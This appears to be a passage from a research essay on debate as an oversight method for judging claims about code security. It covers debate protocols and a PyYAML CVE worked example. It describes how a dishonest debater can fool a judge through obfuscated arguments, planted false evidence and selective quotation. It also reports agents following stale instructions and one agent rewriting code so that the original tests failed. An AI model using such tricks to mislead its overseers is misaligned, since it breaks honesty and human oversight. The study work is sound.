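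The circuit's inputs are fixed, so if every gate's value followed from that gate's inputs, the final value would be right. A claimant who gives a wrong answer must therefore have broken a rule somewhere, and the critic can point to where.

For a circuit of *s* gates, the gate's number takes log₂(*s*) bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. That is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. The judge reads so few bits because the critic names the gate. If the debaters instead worked backwards from the answer one layer at a time, the judge would read one bit per layer plus one, or 1,001 bits for a circuit 1,000 layers deep.

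This can't be improved much, because the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits when the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that reading a logarithmic number of bits is enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently.

A program's run can replace the circuit. Suppose someone calls `store` with a length of −1 on a 64-bit computer. The defender writes out the run: the test on line 4 is false, line 6 copies nothing, and line 7 publishes the buffer. The critic disputes line 6, and the judge only has to check how `memcpy` treats a length of −1.

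The proof assumes an idealised debate in which everybody knows the circuit, the judge never misreads a gate, and the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic always finds the error. The count also leaves out the claimant's work, which for a million gates means writing a million values. In practice, even one "bit" may take a long time to check, since a programmer can need an hour to decide whether one caller validates its input.

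The claim that no input can overflow a buffer is even harder to check. The critic has to propose an input, and the theory assumes that the critic can find the worst one. That assumption can fail badly, as it did when the lcms2 reviewers could not think of a dangerous file smaller than 174 MB. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and tests with real language models among the open problems.

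### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can exploit a critic's limits. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with prime numbers in their prover-estimator paper. A quick test shows that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A debater who claims that it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that each range contains no actual factor. The opponent knows that at least one assertion is false but can't tell which.

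The same thing could happen with code. A defender might sort all possible input files for a parser into groups and claim that no file in any group crashes it. A critic who has a crash log but no copy of the file knows that the claim is wrong but can't tell which group contains the file.

Prover-estimator debate lets the critic express that uncertainty:

1. The prover splits the claim into parts.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each part is true.
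3. The prover picks one part to examine further and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The two repeat this on smaller and smaller parts, until the judge can settle one directly.

The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if the prover correctly named the direction of that error. It can also earn points when the estimates for the parts don't fit the estimate for the whole.

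Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false. Neither side knows which part is false, so the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten parts again in the next round, the error shrinks to one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing, and the estimator wins when neither side can find the flaw.

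This protection also lets an estimator defeat a true argument by doubting many of its parts a little. An honest prover is therefore sure to win only with a "stable" argument, one in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts can't change the conclusion much. The computing power that the proof allows the estimator also grows by a factor of at least eight for each part. That is a factor of at least about 33,000 for five parts and a billion for ten, so the prover has to split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

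The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions, so a particular verdict can still be wrong. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that a faulty definition of stability had caused.

### Claims that one error can overturn

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) turned the idea of stability into a simpler rule, under which a claimant loses if the argument is too sensitive to single errors. The debaters first agree how the answers to a claim's parts will be combined, for example by majority vote. The claimant then splits the claim into parts and states an answer for each. The critic calculates the argument's sensitivity, and the claimant loses at once if it exceeds a limit fixed in advance. Otherwise the critic picks a part at random and the debate continues on it. After a set number of rounds,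 the judge decides the remaining part.

Their example is a claim that holds if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the claimant says that 66 of them are supportive. If there is no majority, at least 17 of the 66 must have been wrongly counted as supportive. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding such a paper, and ten random checks would miss them all only about 5% of the time.

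Now suppose the claimant says that 50 of the 99 papers are supportive. A single error would remove the majority, and one random check might have only a 1-in-50 chance of finding it. To be certain, the critic would have to check all 50. The protocol rejects the argument rather than requiring all those checks.

The exact measure is called fractional block sensitivity. Each part gets a weight of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all parts that meets this condition. With 66 supportive papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and the sensitivity is 3.9; with 50, each gets a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. The critic then picks parts at random, in proportion to their weights. If the claim is false, the false answers together weigh at least 1, so the critic's chance of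 picking one is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

Applied to code, this definition gives very different results for claims that sound like mirror images:

| Claim | Answers the claimant gives | Errors that would reverse it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some path is unsafe | One path is unsafe | That one answer | 1 |
| All 40 callers are safe | 40 callers are safe | Any one answer | 40 |
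| The function itself checks the length | It rejects lengths above 64 and lengths below 0 | Either answer | 2 |

A debater can support the claim "Some path is unsafe" with one example of an unsafe path, and the critic can detect a false example with a single check. The claim "All 40 callers are safe" is false if even one caller is unsafe, so each caller has a weight of 1. Forty callers exceed a limit of four, so the claimant loses in the first round even if every caller is safe.

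Splitting the callers into groups can get around the limit. The claimant could argue that four groups of ten are safe, then split the chosen group into four smaller ones, reaching a single caller in three rounds. Each round would have a sensitivity of at most four. But the chances multiply across rounds, so one debate would be guaranteed only a 1 in 64 chance of catching an unsafe caller. On that guarantee, reaching a 99% chance would take about 290 debates, so it would be quicker to read the 40 callers. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given breakdown, no method limited to questioning the judge does much better.

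The rule therefore favours accusers. An accuser with one real path wins easily, while a defender whose claim is true may lose because they have no robust argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the same bias in their protocol because it offers no way to separate true arguments of this kind from false ones. A defender can sometimes find a sturdier argument, as in the last row of the table, or change the code so that the function checks the length itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest giving precise claims to a proof checker and debating only the rest. For code, a static analysis tool could search the callers, and the debaters could argue about whether it finds them all.

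The critic needs to know less in the protocol by Li and colleagues than in prover-estimator debate. It only has to understand how the argument fits together, not which parts are likely to be false. Honest play is also the best strategy for both sides on every question under this protocol, whatever the opponent does. But both protocols treat the judge's final answer as correct by definition. A narrow question leaves less room for the rhetorical tricks in the detective study, but nobody has tested whether it removes their effect.

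### A worked case: "this yaml.load call is dangerous"

The pull-request dispute came down to the installed version of a library. PyYAML, a Python library that reads data in the YAML format, shows how much can depend on that. A YAML document can contain tags that make PyYAML create Python objects, and an attacker can use some of these to run commands. Suppose a web service contains this line:

```python
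settings = yaml.load(request_body)
```

"Dangerous" is too vague to judge, so the debaters first agree that it means an outsider can run commands on the server through this call. The claim then depends on three facts: the outsider controls the text being loaded, the call uses a loader that acts on harmful tags, and the installed version still has the weakness. An error about any of these would overturn the claim, so its sensitivity is 3, and the judge can check all three.

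Suppose the accuser shows that the text comes directly from a visitor's request. The call doesn't specify a loader, so PyYAML uses its default, which has changed over time. The table combines PyYAML's release notes, *CHANGES*, with four CVE records.

| Installed version | What the call does | Records that apply | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.13 and earlier | Uses the original, unsafe default | CVE-2017-18342 | holds |
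| 5.1 to 5.1.2 | Uses the new default, FullLoader | CVE-2019-20477, CVE-2020-1747, CVE-2020-14343 | holds |
| 5.2 and 5.3 | Uses a FullLoader with one harmful tag removed | CVE-2020-1747, CVE-2020-14343 | holds |
| 5.3.1 | Uses a FullLoader with a further, incomplete fix | CVE-2020-14343 | holds |
| 5.4 and 5.4.1 | Uses a FullLoader without arbitrary Python tags | none of the four | not shown |
| 6.0 and later | Stops with an error | none of the four | fails |

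The accuser first cites the oldest record, the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2017-18342* (2018), as evidence that `yaml.load()` could run arbitrary code from untrusted data in PyYAML versions before 5.1. The defender answers that the project's list of dependencies requires "5.1 or later". That requirement doesn't establish which version is running, but the judge can check by printing `yaml.__version__` on the server.

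If the version is PyYAML 5.3, the 2017 record no longer applies and the accuser needs other evidence. In the 5.3 source code, a call without a named loader prints a warning and then uses FullLoader. Both debaters can quote this file accurately and pass a quotation check. The accuser can quote the warning, which includes the words "the default Loader is unsafe", and the other debater can quote the description of the function that uses FullLoader, where the function is described as handling all tags "except those known to be unsafe on untrusted input".

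The later records settle the debate in the accuser's favor. Launchpad's *CVE 2020-1747* describes a way to run code through FullLoader in versions before 5.3.1, and NVD's *CVE-2020-14343* describes another in versions before 5.4. The defender's quotation was genuine, but it covered only the tags that the developers knew to be unsafe in January 2020.

The judge may need a test as well as a release note, because a fix described in a release note can be incomplete. The defender could cite the release note for version 5.3.1 as evidence that this version prevents the attack, but that fix was incomplete and led to CVE-2020-14343. Version 5.1 had replaced the unsafe default a year earlier, but OSV's *CVE-2019-20477* (2020) attributes the weakness in versions 5.1 to 5.1.2 to an incomplete fix for the 2017 flaw.

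A verdict should also state when the debaters searched, because the available evidence can change. Version 5.3.1 was the newest in the release notes from March 2020 to January 2021, but the National Vulnerability Database didn't publish CVE-2020-14343 until February 2021, three weeks after the fix. A judge who relied on the database in the summer of 2020 would have found no record against 5.3.1 and might have ruled for the defender.

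None of the four records applies to version 5.4.1. The accuser can still cite Ubuntu's (2021) warning that nobody should use FullLoader on untrusted input, and PyYAML's own guidance, which recommends the stricter SafeLoader. These sources support a claim that the line is bad practice, but they don't show that an outsider can run commands. An undiscovered weakness could remain, so whether the judge rejects the claim of command execution or abstains depends on the burden of proof.

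From PyYAML 6.0, `yaml.load` requires a named loader, so the line fails before it reads any data. The service is broken, but an outsider can't run commands through this call. Outdated documentation could mislead the debaters. In February 2024 a PyYAML user complained that most of the official examples still showed the call without a loader.

CVE-2020-14343 does not apply to version 3.13, although its stated range, "before 5.4", appears to include it. The flaw is in FullLoader, which did not exist until 5.1, and Ubuntu marked one of its older releases "not vulnerable" for that reason. An accuser who cited this record against 3.13 would be using the wrong evidence, even though the verdict would be right.

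In the other case, Arch Linux's *CVE-2017-18342* gives the affected range for the oldest flaw as "before 4.1" instead of "before 5.1". GCVE's *BREW-aerleon-CVE-2017-18342* (2026) explains that the developers had planned the fix for 4.1 but withdrew that release. A quotation checker would not have caught this mistake, though it doesn't change the verdict for any listed version because the release notes list nothing between 3.13 and 5.1.

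The programmer may fix the broken line on version 6.0 by adding a loader. If the fix is `Loader=yaml.SafeLoader`, none of these records supports the accusation. If it is `Loader=yaml.UnsafeLoader`, the call is dangerous again even though the library is up to date. Semgrep, a tool that searches code for risky patterns, has a rule called *avoid-pyyaml-load* that flags both that loader and the confusingly named `yaml.Loader` as unsafe. The judge therefore has to read the exact call as well as the version number.

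## How missing, wrong and irrelevant evidence changes the verdict

In the PyYAML dispute, the debaters could correct a misleading source because a better one was available. Often the judge has only the misleading source, or none. The table lists the common failures and how each tends to shift the verdict.

| Failure | Example | Usual effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | No CVE record matches the code | Towards "safe", if the judge treats silence as clearance |
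| Wrong version | The page for PyTorch 2.1 in a dispute about 2.0 | Towards whatever is true of the other version |
| Outdated page | A project guide describes a convention the code has dropped | Towards the old behaviour |
| Similar but unrelated record | A past overflow in a different parser | Towards "vulnerable", or towards "safe" once a critic refutes the match |
| True but irrelevant fact | "The function checks the file name", in a dispute about a length | Towards the side that cites it |
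| Selective quotation | A length check without the line that allows negative lengths | Towards the side that quotes it |
| Same evidence for both sides | A general description that fits both of two programs | Towards a tie, or the same verdict on both |

Someone may also plant false evidence, for example in a code comment. A judge should therefore treat any text that an interested party could have written as a claim that needs checking.

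### What a search result is worth

How much a search should change a judge's confidence in a claim depends on how likely the claim was beforehand, how often the search finds a record when the claim is true, and how often it returns a false match when the claim is false. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 claims that a released library contains a particular flaw, and 100 of them are true. The database has records for 70 of the 100 real flaws. The search returns a false match for 5% of the 900 false claims, perhaps because two products have similar names or a record gives the wrong affected range.

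| Search result | True claims | False claims | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| No match | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |

A match raises the probability that a claim is true from 10% to about 61%, so nearly four in ten matched claims are false. A miss lowers the probability from 10% to only about 3.4%. If other evidence had raised the probability to 50%, a miss would still leave a 24% chance that the claim was true.

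The value of a match depends heavily on the false-match rate. If the search returned false matches for 20% of the false claims, a match would raise the probability that a claim is true to only 28%. These numbers are illustrative, since the published figures on database errors do not include a false-match rate.

For code too new to have a record, the search finds none of the real flaws. Any match it returns is false, and false matches are equally likely whether or not the code is flawed. The probability that the code is flawed therefore stays at 10% after either a match or a miss.

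### When the deciding code is missing

Models differ in how they judge a function when its own code does not settle the claim. According to *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 more often declined to call a function vulnerable when the answer depended on code they could not see. Gemini more often acted on the code it could see. It detected 12 vulnerable functions that the other models all missed, including one that used an input's second dimension without checking that the input had one, but it also raised more false alarms. If a debate's designer doesn't specify which side has the burden of proof, the choice of judge model may determine which side bears it.

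*When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) argues that whether a bug report about an incomplete program is correct depends on what one assumes about the missing part. For example, the earlier `store` function without its length check is dangerous if any caller passes a length above 64, and safe otherwise. A judge who cannot see the callers can give a verdict only by assuming one or the other, and should state that assumption.

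Supplying the missing code helps if it is the right code. *ChainVul* (2026) gave models the code containing each flaw's root cause as well as the code around its fix. This raised their F1 scores by 7.5% to 13.0% on flaws that depended on the wider context. But the benchmark uses known flaws, and a debater investigating a new claim doesn't know in advance where the root cause is. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5 Mini, with different amounts of surrounding code. Only three of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, and in all three, less code gave better results.

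A judge may also reach a verdict with no relevant evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), judges received 300 factual claims with evidence that belonged to other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters still gave verdicts on 43 claims, 27 of them correct, and one with 27 billion gave verdicts on 21, 17 of them correct. The correct verdicts may be due to facts the models had learned in training, which would help much less with private or newly written code.

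### Outdated pages that override the code

A model can follow outdated documentation even when it has read the code that contradicts it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects, each with an instruction file for AI agents. The file specified one convention, such as reporting progress with `print`, while all the existing code used another, such as `logging`. Two agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project.

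When the file and the code conflicted, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex CLI mentioned it in only two runs. Codex CLI also changed existing code to follow the file's convention in 20 runs, and 17 of those runs ended with the original tests failing.

Xu and Wu attribute this to agents receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to put instructions first so that text hidden in a document cannot redirect them. When Xu and Wu added a sentence in which they told the agents to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, 91.4% of choices followed the code. All runs with the added sentence passed the tests, compared with 89.4% of runs without it.

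The experiment concerns writing code. Following the team's file is often reasonable there, because the file may describe a new convention that the old code has not yet adopted. A judge deciding what a program does has less reason to prefer the file. Debate designers could instruct the judge to trust the code over the documentation on what the program does, and the documentation over the code on what its developers intended.

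Outdated files are common enough to matter. Xu and Wu cite a check of 356 public repositories, which found that 23.0% had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed. *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (2026) used a model to look for code changes that required an update to the README, the page that introduces a project. In one group of cases, 21.5% were necessary updates that the developers had overlooked.

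### Similar records and irrelevant facts

A search for past vulnerabilities can fail because the collection has no relevant case, the search misses one that is there, or the model misapplies the one it finds. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) measured these problems separately in two systems, LLM4Vuln and Vul-RAG, which compares the causes and fixes of past flaws. LLM4Vuln had entries for 92 weakness types, but these included only six of the 23 types in its own test set.

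On a sample of PrimeVul functions, the first three results included the right weakness type 43% of the time for Vul-RAG and 12% of the time for LLM4Vuln. These figures may overstate how often the results were relevant, because two vulnerabilities of the same type, such as buffer overflows, can have unrelated causes.

Kaniewski and colleagues then built Vul-RAG's collection from the test cases themselves, so that it described the exact flaw being tested. The search nearly always ranked a relevant entry first or close to it. Yet the models, all open ones with at most about 33 billion parameters, got only 51% of PrimeVul pairs right on average. Scores ranged from 13% for Llama-3.2-3B to 73% for Qwen3.6-27B. The best model had scored 22% with the ordinary collection. Finding the right record therefore helps a great deal, but a weak model can still misapply it.

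Adding more records did not always help. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B as the judge, the pair-correct rate on Linux kernel functions rose from 20% with a quarter of Vul-RAG's original collection to 26% with three quarters, then fell to 23% with all of it. Kaniewski and colleagues suggest that poor entries may have crowded out better ones, but a three-point drop on 586 pairs could easily be due to chance.

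Sometimes retrieved examples change only how often a system flags code as vulnerable. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) tested a group of agents on 100 vulnerable and 102 fixed Python samples. Without retrieved examples, the agents flagged 92.0% of the vulnerable samples and 94.1% of the fixed ones. With examples, they flagged 82.7% and 85.0%. The false positive rate and the share of vulnerabilities found both fell by about nine points, and the agents still couldn't tell the two groups apart.

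In *VulTriage* (2026), removing the retrieved descriptions of weaknesses raised the false positive rate on 131 PrimeVul pairs from 44% to 56% and lowered overall accuracy, so the descriptions seem to have helped the system recognise fixed code.

Irrelevant facts often do little harm on their own. *Trusting the Tool* gave two DeepSeek configurations true notes about operations unrelated to the flaw, and their accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. In *SWE-QA* (2026), a set of questions about code, adding irrelevant passages lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 0.04 points and the small gemma-3-4b's by about one point. The harm may be greater when a system treats every extra item as another opportunity to report a flaw, as AEGIS seems to do when it examines more suspicious lines.

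Filtering retrieved material can reduce noise, but a strict filter also discards useful cases. Zhu and colleagues found that VulInstruct worked best with a moderate relevance threshold. For systems that write code, *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) suggests skipping retrieval when the retrieved code is likely to conflict with the task. That would be a poor rule for a judge, because the conflict may be the most important thing to examine.

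### False assurances do more harm than false alarms

Wrong evidence is more dangerous when it favours the defender. *Trusting the Tool* tested this with notes written in the style of a program-analysis tool. Some falsely stated that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked, and others falsely stated that a fixed function lacked a check. In both cases, the function's code contradicted the note.

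Deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the same operations and 64% when given the false assurances. Four of seven other models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any of the 11 configurations, and they raised the share of fixed functions that deepseek-chat cleared from 67% to 79%.

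The model's written answers suggest why. When a note wrongly said that a check was missing, deepseek-chat usually looked for the check, found it and disputed the note. It disputed 80% of these false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, which it often repeated as facts before moving on to other operations. When the experimenters asked it to verify each note separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could identify most false assurances but often did not check them unprompted.

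This suggests that in a debate, a defender's false claim that "line 12 checks the length" may do more damage than an accuser's false claim that nothing checks it. An opponent could correct this imbalance by disputing the defender's claim, but none of these tests included an opponent. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports that the author's identity, the commit message and earlier verdicts can also bias models' security judgements.

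### Judges that pick a side when the evidence conflicts

A selective quotation misleads by leaving out evidence for the other side. Showing the judge the evidence for both sides helps only if the judge takes both into account. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether judges do so, using 150 factual claims that a public dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The judges could answer "conflicting", and their instructions explained that verdict in detail and gave three examples.

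A panel of three models nevertheless chose a side on 18.7% of the claims, and four newer models judging alone did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 96%.

Some of the judges had apparently detected the conflict. When Xu asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the models answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had picked a side. More retrieval would not have corrected those verdicts, because the judges already had both parts of the evidence. The rates may be somewhat inaccurate, since nobody has independently checked the dataset's "conflicting" labels.

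### A few checks can be worse than none

A judge who can check only a few statements may do worse than one who can check none. A 2026 experiment tested this with 106 questions about three fictional worlds rather than about code. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, read a description of the relevant world and debated each question three times. One defended the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one.

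The judge could not read the description, but it could query a third copy of the model about whether the description supported a particular statement. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B judge | Llama 3 8B judge | Debates per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% | 318 |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% | 318 |
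| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% | 318 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% | 318 |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested | 39 |

With the larger judge, the dishonest side won about six debates without checks and about 30 with two checks. It won none with twenty checks, but this result is much less certain because it comes from only 39 debates. If its true win rate were still 5.3%, as with five checks, it would have about a 12% chance of winning none of the 39.

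The experimenter read the debates that the judges had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them, and found two main causes. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge asked the checking model about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the model wrongly rejected it. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the right answer was "not addressed". The checking model answered "no", and the judge trusted the honest debater less as a result.

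In about 80% of its cases, the smaller judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The checking model confirmed the statement, and the judge took the confirmation as support for the wrong answer. The same could happen in a code dispute if a judge confirmed that a function checks its file name and then trusted the defender about the length.

The experimenter doubted that these results reveal a deep weakness in debate. A better checking model might remove most of the first problem, and the second was already less common with the larger judge. The smaller judge may also have been too weak for the task, and it often ran out of room for text when it asked many questions. The larger judge was already right 98% of the time without checks, so checks could raise its accuracy only slightly but could lower it much more.

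The judge also chose which statements to check. In cross-examination, the critic instead points to the disputed step, which might avoid wasting checks on irrelevant facts. The experiment did not test this approach.

### When the same evidence fits both programs

Splitting an answer into small claims and checking each one seems a natural way to make a judge more reliable. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for answers based on retrieved documents. A solver writes an answer, and a proposer turns it into short factual questions. A checker then answers those questions from the documents without seeing the solver's answer, so it can't simply agree with the solver.

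In *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (September 2026), Aly, Assaf and Kobti applied MARCH to pairs of programs written to solve the same problem, one correct and one with a subtle bug. The checker had no retrieved documents, only the problem and the program under review. The system examined each program separately and chose the one that kept more of its claims after checking. All the agents ran on small Qwen3 models with 8 or 14 billion parameters.

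MARCH picked the correct program in 20.7% of comparisons, while the same models picked it in 73.4% when prompted directly. Random guessing would have scored 50%. MARCH scored lower because it often returned a tie, which counted as a failure. The proposer frequently generated identical questions for both programs. If the question was "Does this program handle an empty list?" and the checker's answer was yes for both, there was no basis for choosing between them. The checker also accepted 80.7% of the claims it examined.

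Li and colleagues trained the model in their original system for the three roles, whereas Aly and colleagues appear to have used Qwen3 models without that training. The lack of training may explain part of the failure.

Aly and colleagues conclude that useful evidence must be independent of the answer under review and must differ between the two candidates. Without independence, the checker rereads the answer and agrees with it. They note that retrieved documents automatically differ between the candidates, which may be why researchers rarely state that condition.

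For code, the second condition requires that applying the evidence to the two programs gives different results, even if the evidence itself is the same for both. For example, a single test input can distinguish two programs if one returns the right output and the other does not. Similarly, a vulnerable function and its fixed version have the same callers, but learning that a caller passes lengths up to 100 helps the judge see why only the version without a limit is dangerous.

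Aly and colleagues also tried a simple form of abstention. If the proposer asked identical questions about both programs, the system withheld its verdict before running the checker.

| Difficulty | Direct verdict | MARCH | Comparisons kept | MARCH on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.3% | 28.7% | 62.5% | 43.5% |
| Medium | 75.0% | 21.2% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| Hard | 45.1% | 13.5% | 37.9% | 28.9% |
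| All | 73.4% | 20.7% | 50.6% | 36.9% |

Abstaining on about half of the comparisons raised accuracy on the rest from 20.7% to 36.9%. MARCH would therefore have been right on only about 4% of the comparisons where it abstained, so the rule discarded few correct verdicts. But abstention produced no new correct verdicts, and MARCH remained less accurate than both the coin flip and the direct judge. The rule is better used to warn that the questions cannot support a verdict than to make this judge reliable.

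In the paper's text, the share of comparisons with identical questions is 76.6%, but the table implies 49.4%. The higher figure may come from a different set of runs.

### Stating the search and adding a second source

A debater who reports an empty search should name the collection, the search terms, the software version and the date, because the judge cannot test a bare claim that "no record exists". If the debater writes "The National Vulnerability Database had no record for PyYAML 5.3.1 on 1 August 2020", the judge can see that a later search might find one and that nobody has yet looked in OSV, another vulnerability database.

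More detail helps only if the judge uses it. In one test in *Trusting the Tool*, each note included the source line it cited, but models still accepted false assurances that the line contradicted. Telling deepseek-chat to treat assurances as unverified claims at first raised its detection of vulnerable functions from 64% to 82%. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance.

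A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model compared each note with the code, and a second call gave the verdict, with the refuted notes marked as contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss of accuracy when the notes were true. Another model, qwen-plus, gained six points, which could be due to chance. Unlike the judge in the fictional-worlds experiment, the checking step examined every note and was given the relevant code.

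A second source can help even more if it is independent. In the earlier example, a match in a second database with the same error rates would raise the probability from 61% to about 96%, and a second miss would lower it from 3.4% to 1.1%. If the second database had copied the first, its result would not change the probability.

Second opinions from other judges have the same limitation. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that one round of debate among a panel of judges removed most of their disagreement. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% moved towards the majority the judges had been shown. Accuracy barely changed, but every wrong decision became unanimous, so disagreement no longer warned of errors. Much of the convergence also occurred when judges reconsidered without seeing each other's verdicts. A designer who wants to use disagreement as a warning should therefore record each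 judge's first verdict before any discussion.

### When a judge should abstain

Abstaining makes sense when a wrong verdict would be worse than leaving the question open. If asking a programmer to investigate is a fifth as bad as a wrong verdict, the judge should abstain whenever the chance of being wrong is above 20%. In the search example, a match leaves a 39% chance that "affected" is wrong, so the judge should abstain and ask for more evidence. If the search finds no match, "not affected" has a 3.4% chance of being wrong, so the judge can decide, unless missing a real flaw would be far worse than a false alarm.

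This rule needs a realistic estimate of the chance of error. The panel in Xu's mask example was 96% confident in a verdict that ignored half the evidence, so a confidence threshold would not have stopped that verdict.

Models also abstain more readily when evidence is missing than when it is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three models with at most 8 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, with instructions to abstain if the supplied passages were insufficient. When no passage contained the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage had been altered to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. The models had been told to abstain only when evidence was insufficient, and a fluent false passage looks sufficient.

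Comparing each answer with the model's memory reduced the 41.6% to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers. For code, the installed source or a test run would usually be better to compare against than memory.

A judge that abstains too often is also useless. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, detected every contradiction between sources but abstained on 25.9% of the questions it had enough information to answer. A debate that rewarded abstention too much could encourage the same behavior.

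A system may abstain even when its judge has given a verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 293 factual claims. In their simplest set-up, with small collections of relevant passages, the system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence could decide. The judge had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those, and the system's automatic validation rules overturned its verdicts on the other 18.

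One of those 18 claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted this but entered "supported" in the verdict field. The validation rules then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because there was no supporting passage. The rules caught a real inconsistency, but asking the judge to correct it would probably have been more useful than abstaining.

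When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with full ones, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model search repeatedly did not recover the loss. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a similar mixture of errors in a judge that searches the web. Some searches went off topic, some found too little, and sometimes the judge misread evidence that contained the answer. If a system keeps a copy of what the judge received, its designers can tell these cases apart. Otherwise, they may add more searching when the judge already had the evidence it needed.

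## Testing whether evidence helps, and training on the verdicts

A log of what the judge received can explain one wrong verdict. Finding out whether evidence improves verdicts in general requires a controlled experiment.

### The four-way test

In the simplest design, the same judge decides the same claims under four conditions: alone, with a file of evidence, after a debate without the file, and after a debate in which everyone has the file. The experimenter can measure how much the evidence adds with and without debate. If it adds more with debate, the debaters are helping the judge use it, perhaps by pointing out the line that matters. If it adds less, debate and evidence may be helping the judge in the same way, such as by prompting the judge to look for a missing length check.

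All four conditions should use about the same amount of compute. A debate makes several model calls, and extra calls can raise accuracy without any argument, as majority voting does. The lone judge should therefore get the same amount of compute, which it could use to make several independent attempts and take a vote. The evidence also needs a control, because a longer input can change how often a model flags code, regardless of its content. Substituting an equally long file from an unrelated case would show whether this happens.

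The table sorts the results from earlier sections into the four conditions. The figures are net pair scores in percentage points, and a dash means that the study did not run that condition.

| System and test | Model | One agent, no evidence | One agent, evidence | Debate, no evidence | Debate, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulTrial, PrimeVul | GPT-4o | 2.5 | – | 7.1 | – |
| AEGIS, PrimeVul | DeepSeek-V3.1 | – | 6.0 | – | 13.6 |
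| CLEAR, PrimeVul | GPT-4o mini | −0.2 | −0.2 to 2.3 | −32.1 | 10.6 |
| CLEAR, Java | GPT-4o mini | 1.1 | −0.6 to 3.2 | 0.9 | 10.2 |

Only CLEAR has a figure in every column. On the Java pairs, past cases added about nine points when several agents debated, but changed a single agent's score by about two points in either direction. Debate may therefore help a model use evidence, but with only 66 pairs, the difference could easily be chance. Yun and colleagues also gave the single agents different instructions, simpler searches and fewer model calls. The −32.1 on PrimeVul probably reflects a fault, so it can't serve as a baseline.

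AEGIS shows that a two-sided argument helps when the evidence stays the same. The full system got 122 pairs right. Without the argument, it never got more than about 70, however many suspicious lines Fang and colleagues let it examine. But an auditor still reviewed each verdict in this "one agent" version, and Fang and colleagues ran no version that had the evidence trace but neither the argument nor the audit.

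Elasky and colleagues came closest to equalising compute when they added a second consultant on the programming tasks. The second consultant raised the score by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing, which could be chance and is far less than debate added. With the small Qwen3-4B judge, it lowered the score by 5.6 points. These experiments used no outside evidence, so they cover only half of the design.

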